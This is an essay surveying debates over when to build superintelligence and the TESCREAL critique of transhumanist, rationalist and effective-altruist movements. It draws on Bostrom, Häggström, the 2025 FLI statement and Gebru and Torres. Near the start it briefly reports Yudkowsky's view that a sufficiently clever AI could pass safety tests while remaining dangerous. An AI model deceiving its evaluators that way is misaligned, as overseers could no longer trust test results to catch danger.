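Builders could use test results to decide how long to wait. In another version of the model, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date, and it works only if the people in charge follow the rule. Yudkowsky would object most to relying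 on tests, since he thinks a sufficiently clever AI could pass them and still be dangerous.

Bostrom says his models do not support any particular policy. He warns that a pause might come too early, drive the work underground or into the military, or become a permanent ban. He sees fewer dangers when a leading company uses its lead to take precautions, because that pause ends by itself once a rival catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead, which is shorter than many of the waits in his models.

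In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. The year before, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) had imagined a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing you and the two relatives beside you. You would refuse. Bostrom can answer that passengers in a taxi are not already dying. But a heart patient can refuse an operation that risks only his own life, while an AI company would risk everyone's life without asking.

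Bostrom's arithmetic also doesn't account for how deaths are distributed. In a footnote, he allows the risk to be read as the fraction of people who die. In his simplest model, it would then be worth building an AI that is certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the other 4% 1,400 more years each, because people would live another 56 years on average instead of 40. Few people would accept this, so most must care about more than life expectancy.

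In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A reply defended the paper's focus on existing people as one part of a more complex ethics, a part that deserves study on its own. Bostrom writes in the preface that he had planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal point of view too, but set this aside and might never do it. That analysis could reverse the result, as his 2003 paper shows.

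### Answers to the calls of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced technology, issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 30,000 people signed within days, including Hinton and Bengio. The proposed ban covers only superintelligence, not all AI development.

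Leading rationalists supported the statement against building superintelligence for now. The rationalist blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that Soares would have written a different text but did not want to quarrel over small differences, and that he felt the same. Zvi also quotes another signatory, the technology critic Tristan Harris, who answered the objection that China would never cooperate by saying that President Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with the United States to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. That agreement is encouraging, but it required little sacrifice from either country, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require both to give up something they want.

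Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) presents the case of transhumanists who favour AI development. It notes that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, drew more than 30,000 signatures and stopped nobody. It argues that companies want the profits and armies want the weapons, that a Western ban would leave the field to China, rogue states and criminals, and that the only protection from a bad superintelligence is a good one. The writer also believes humanity has a cosmic duty to give birth to "mind children", so no evidence about safety would win him over completely.

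The failure of the 2023 letter is good evidence that companies do not stop when asked, but weaker evidence about whether a law would make them stop. The writer is also inconsistent, because he thinks governments are too competitive to agree on a ban but wants them to cooperate internationally to ensure superintelligence is safe.

The Future of Life Institute's other campaigns may make it hard for even sympathetic transhumanists to join. *Keep The Future Human* (2026), its preamble to a January 2026 meeting, describes a broad coalition against replacing people with machines and deplores an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Successionists want to replace humanity, but all transhumanists, including Yudkowsky, want to alter it. He and the institute both want to stop superintelligence, but he hopes that cleverer humans will one day solve the problem,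 and some of the institute's allies would presumably oppose creating such people too.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Both had worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read essay about the near future of AI. The authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They want slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries. Spreading power also answers part of Miller's objection, since he fears a single winner.

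If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to be worth it for people alive now, according to the first row of the table on delay. If the risk is one in ten, as Ord estimates, that means removing about three quarters of it. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain would need research to remove only a small part of the risk. Longtermists would accept the delay on either estimate, as long as it reduced the risk by some amount.

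The idea of slowing down also spread to the people building AI. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter, appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Earlier that year, Häggström had attacked both Amodei and Bostrom in the same article, calling a paper by each of them accelerationist. Pacing is a compromise that each community has some reason to object to. MIRI's reasoning implies that a slower race still ends with a machine nobody can control, while More's implies that people who want to slow AI must first show that serious harm is probable. Pacing comes closest to what Bostrom, the AI Futures Project and many effective altruists want, although Bostrom would save most of the delay for the end.

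### Where they agree

Hughes wrote that technoprogressives, transhumanists and singularitarians all start from the belief that technology will change rapidly and radically this century. Rationalists and accelerationists share this belief. They all think superhuman AI is possible and important enough to plan for now, while many other people still consider it science fiction. In his 2013 survey of his institute's readers, Hughes found that every group wanted the institute to give more priority to preventing global catastrophes.

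Most of them also want similar things from the future. More, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hughes all want people to have much longer lives and greater abilities. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced geniuses. Their dispute with More is therefore about when to build it and who should be allowed to. Successionists and the founders of e/acc are exceptions, because they do not insist on a human future.

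## Whether they form one ideology: the TESCREAL dispute

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the differences between these communities matter less than what they share. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and then founded DAIR, an independent research institute. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist, and James Hughes's institute promoted their early writing. Gebru and Torres began working together in late 2022, and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL because words like "singularitarianism" made their drafts unreadable. Torres (2023) explained the acronym to a general audience in June, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Marc Andreessen had already called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile by then. Gebru and Torres published the full argument, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

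TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism comes from Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which predicts that people will merge with machines, leave biology behind and learn to engineer space and time. *TESCREAL*, a reference entry by Torres, also traces cosmism back to the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century, one of whom, Nikolai Fedorov, wanted science to resurrect the dead.

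Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. They claim that the seven ideologies descend from eugenics and keep its prejudices, that the same people and donors support them, that they promise the same utopia, and that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Any of these four claims could be true without the others. Gebru and Torres also offer practical advice that an engineer could accept without believing any of the history. They recommend building systems with well-defined tasks, because nobody can design proper tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

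Critics use this history against alignment research. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a quarrel between alignment researchers and researchers who study the harm AI already does, especially to minorities. Some in the second group argue that alignment's origins undermine its moral and intellectual legitimacy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the thesis and adds that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not really include Black people.

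### Descent from eugenics

Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. An article from the University of Fribourg calls him the movement's intellectual father and quotes his warning at a 1962 symposium that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that people's inherited abilities were declining. The link between transhumanism and eugenics is therefore real but thin, since Huxley called for spiritual development in his 1957 essay and the Extropians got their politics and hopes from other people.

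A shared origin also proves little by itself. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the accelerationists borrowed, was a committed eugenicist who also developed much of modern statistics, but using his methods to analyse a clinical trial doesn't make the trial eugenic. Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that the eugenic attitudes survived, and much of their evidence concerns Nick Bostrom.

In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom sent an email to the Extropians' list during a discussion about blunt speech. He wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. In January 2023 he learned that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, so he published the email himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it completely and said it did not represent his views,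 then or now. Many readers found the apology inadequate because he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford investigated, and Bostrom later reported that it had concluded he was not a racist and his apology was sincere.

The email is damaging evidence about Bostrom at 23 and about what people could post on the list. Gebru and Torres also cite other messages from 1996 in which leading members ranked races by intelligence, according to Globaia, an organisation that has published a digest of the paper. Some members worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists and neo-Nazis. Quotations like these show that such views were present among the Extropians. But Gebru and Torres call discriminatory attitudes "pervasive" in today's communities, and showing how common they are requires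 a count.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself. This is an old eugenic fear, and its inclusion supports Gebru and Torres's argument. But Bostrom also wrote in the paper that measured IQ had been rising, and that human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the problem irrelevant first.

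The second piece of evidence, which is harder to explain away, is a score for people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested, called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"). According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, someone with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. People who worked on AI got the highest values, while people who worked on poverty or climate change got low ones. A charity may reasonably look for clever staff, but this score comes uncomfortably close to ranking people by IQ.

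The charge fits less well on AI. Eugenicists commonly treated intelligence as a sign of a person's worth. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, by contrast, came to argue that a mind can be vastly intelligent and want nothing of value. They do think intelligence gives its owner enormous power, but a person can believe that about machines without ranking human races or wanting anybody to have fewer children.

### Choice and coercion

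Transhumanists usually reply that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people whom officials considered "feeble-minded", and did not repeal its law until 1979. Transhumanists want parents to decide for themselves, and Bostrom's 2003 FAQ condemned coercive eugenics outright. Philosophers sometimes call this position "liberal eugenics", a term that still classes it as eugenics but distinguishes it from the coercive kind.

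The reply works against a comparison with sterilisation laws, but it is weaker against eugenics as a whole, because eugenicists also tried persuasion. Jaiswal explains that first-wave eugenicists wanted to spread desirable traits as well as to stop "unfit" people from having children. On this view, their project is objectionable because it rests on the belief that some kinds of people are better than others, and a free market in embryos could express that belief as well as a government could.

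South Korea shows how this can happen. In 1990, about 116 boys were born there for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of about 105, because many parents who learned they were expecting a girl chose an abortion. The government had not ordered this and had forbidden doctors to reveal the sex of a fetus. Thousands of private decisions, made under pressure from relatives who wanted a son, led to a result that a eugenics program might have aimed for.

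But the figure was back to normal by about 2007, as attitudes to daughters changed, and a state programme with offices and quotas might not have corrected itself so easily. The rejoinder also covers a lot of ordinary medicine, because if any choice about a child's genes is eugenic, then so is a couple's decision to screen embryos for a fatal disease, which many countries allow. Bostrom made this point in his apology, when he said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word. Critics who use the wider meaning have to say which choices are wrong and why, since calling a choice eugenic no longer shows that it is wrong.

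### The same people and the same money

The overlap in people, funding and institutions best supports Gebru and Torres's case for treating the movements together. The Extropians' mailing list connected More, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom. Thiel gave money to the Singularity Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In Globaia's digest, Bostrom is a leading figure in four of the seven movements and Yudkowsky in three.

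Even so, ordinary members may not hold all seven sets of beliefs. Suppose half of 640 transhumanists are also Extropians, half of those are also singularitarians, and so on through the list. Each movement then overlaps heavily with the next, yet only 10 of the 640 people belong to all seven. The real proportions are unknown, but the surveys found clear differences even between rationalists and effective altruists, particularly in how many were libertarians.

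Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say a group of current and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz, Buterin and Andreessen, has contributed tens of billions of dollars to the TESCREAL bundle. That figure can be right only if it includes promised fortunes or investments in companies. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder among these movements, had given away roughly $4 billion by 2025, and much of that went to causes such as malaria rather than to bringing about a posthuman future.

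### One utopia or several

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. This is the boldest of the four claims, since the two groups often attack each other.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts part of the TESCREAL argument. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted and Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people, but both believe that human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI is among the most important technologies, and humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Someone new to Silicon Valley needs to know these shared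 assumptions to follow its arguments.

Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the assumptions behind a conversation for a creed that everyone in it holds. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Torres has since answered this objection in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, saying that the bundle's core is a libertarian kind of transhumanism and that only people who believe we ought to create a posthuman species count as TESCREALists. (Torres adds that Gebru may see this differently.) Brennan's effective altruists therefore don't count. This definition is clearer than the acronym, but it requires critics to show what each person believes, because being a rationalist or an effective altruist is no longer enough to make someone a TESCREAList.

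Torres also imagines a party in Silicon Valley. One guest wants superintelligent machines to replace people, another wants everybody to upload their minds, and a third wants to pause AI research until someone solves alignment. They quarrel, and one storms out. But all of them expect superintelligence soon and want conscious posthumans to fill the universe, so Torres considers their differences "relatively small variations".

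How small these differences seem depends on what one wants. To someone who wants ordinary human beings to go on living on Earth, a world of uploads and a world of alien machines may be equally unwelcome, and Torres is right that few people in these movements speak for this view. But some people in them would let machines kill everyone while others are trying to prevent it, and that difference matters to the people who would die. Knowing that someone is a TESCREAList also wouldn't help a government predict whether that person will lobby for a treaty against superintelligence or for the repeal of every restriction on it.

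On policy, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. By Brennan's account, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky still disagree about the purpose of stopping, since Yudkowsky would like a friendly superintelligence to exist one day. The dispute between accelerationists and those who want a halt therefore weakens the claim that they share a single vision, but not the claim that they have common origins, because people who learned from the same mailing list can reach opposite conclusions.

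Torres's deeper worry is that a promise of paradise could justify anything done to reach it. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2019 that for some purposes we may ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. Brennan answers that moral philosophers often discuss alarming cases, that longtermists try to refute arguments for sacrificing people to tiny probabilities, and that Torres has found them doing little more than fundraising, lobbying and talking to journalists. Brennan thinks longtermists and Torres disagree mainly about facts. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of extinction at one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from AI, and if he reversed those numbers, the same philosophy would lead him to campaign against air travel.

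That is mostly right, though the choice between AI safety and malaria nets can also depend on whether future people count. Brennan also spends much of the essay attacking Torres's calls to end economic growth and technological innovation. Those calls may be mistaken, but that has no bearing on whether the seven movements share an ideology.

### The missing technoprogressives

The acronym has no letter for the technoprogressives. Hughes, who had spent years opposing libertarian transhumanists, replied with Eli Sennesh in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles, and they defended a left futurism that would make advanced technology serve everybody. History supports them, since Haldane and Bernal, whose forecasts of artificial wombs and bionic bodies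 the transhumanists inherited, were both communists.

"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for the TESCREAL argument. Gebru and Torres rely on published essays, public grants and open friendships. A conspiracy also requires people who know what they are doing, and Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not know how close they are to these ideas.

The complaint that TESCREAL groups incompatible principles together is stronger. Globaia lists the World Transhumanist Association among the organisations in the bundle, and Hughes was the association's executive director for years. Left-wingers outnumbered libertarians in the association's surveys. If libertarian transhumanism is the core of the bundle, as Torres now says, the letter T covers many people who reject that core, including technoprogressives, who can want posthumans as well as high taxes and strict regulation.

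They weaken the claim about AGI much less. Hughes's institute had little money and founded no AI company. Gebru and Torres can say that they are explaining the movement that gained power, not Hughes's.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to turn the critics' method of tracing ideas to their origins against them. It argues that their talk of millenarianism echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. That may be true, but it doesn't refute their criticism, just as Huxley's support for eugenics doesn't refute a belief about AI.

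### What drives the race to build AGI

Gebru and Torres claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, but not that everyone building it believes in them. Torres challenges sceptics to tell the history of the race without mentioning people from all seven movements.

The early history of the AGI companies supports Torres's argument. DeepMind's founders included Goertzel's former employee Shane Legg, and they found an investor through the Singularity Summit. Musk, who helped start OpenAI, has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Torres notes that the *New York Times* described Sam Altman as a product of the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Dario Amodei was an early effective altruist. In 2010 few investors expected a company to make money from AGI, so it is reasonable to look for other motives in the people who tried to build it.

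But a person can be essential to the history even if one of his beliefs is not. Goertzel employed Legg and popularised the term "AGI" before he wrote his cosmist manifesto, and DeepMind opened in the year he published it. Removing cosmism would change nothing in this sequence of events. Longtermism got its name only in the late 2010s, after DeepMind and OpenAI were founded, although Bostrom had made its central argument in 2003. Torres's challenge shows that these people knew one another, but not that all seven ideologies were causes.

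The ideologies explain well why a few people started pursuing AGI so early, but money and rivalry explain much better why their competitors followed. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies like OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and then made it central to their marketing. Once large neural networks could write and program, companies with no known link to the Extropians, including several in China, had ordinary commercial reasons to join the race.

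A company's behavior when belief and profit conflict could help decide between these explanations. If it kept pursuing AGI after its investors had lost interest, that would support Gebru and Torres, while dropping AGI for a more profitable line of software would support the commercial explanation.

### Was safety a disguise?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, goes further than Gebru and Torres, who say that the movements overlap. In the working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023), Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism and says that effective altruism's leaders and donors intend it to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid.

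Her account begins with the break from the Extropians' libertarianism. In 2002 Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make the new technologies safe and share them fairly. Transhumanists then presented their aims as a way to save lives, which she calls "transhumanitarianism". Also in 2002, the Singularity Institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry.

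In her account, this approach still sounded too optimistic, so they began to emphasize danger. She compares the change to inoculation, because a movement that admits its own risks first is harder to attack. Her key text is Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which advises putting safety before speed. She also finds the Extropians' goals strikingly similar to the projects that the FTX Future Fund wanted to pay for.

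Her best discovery is how early some of this language appeared. The Singularity Institute was comparing charities by the good they do per dollar about seven years before Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can. Bostrom's concept of existential risk also supports her on one important point. It covers permanent stagnation, so "safety" in his sense includes a duty to build the technology eventually, which general readers would not guess.

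However, the documents do not show a disguise. Hughes meant what he said about the welfare state, Yudkowsky stopped trying to build an AI when he turned to safety, and Holden Karnofsky began as a critic of the Singularity Institute. Gleiberman's idea of inoculation also makes her thesis hard to test, because if both optimism about AI and fear of it promote transhumanism, nothing a transhumanist says could count against it.

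Donors' spending could count against her. If effective altruism exists to advance transhumanism, its big donors should spend more and more on cryonics, life extension and human enhancement as their influence grows, and should refuse to fund campaigns to stop AI. The founders' private letters could settle the matter more directly. Letters from around 2009 that describe the work on poverty as a way to recruit people for AI would largely prove her right. Effective altruists have publicly worried that newcomers who join because of malaria and then hear mostly about AI may feel tricked. But if the letters show Ord, MacAskill and Karnofsky arguing sincerely about malaria and changing their minds one at a time, then transhumanists persuaded them and the movement was not a Trojan horse.
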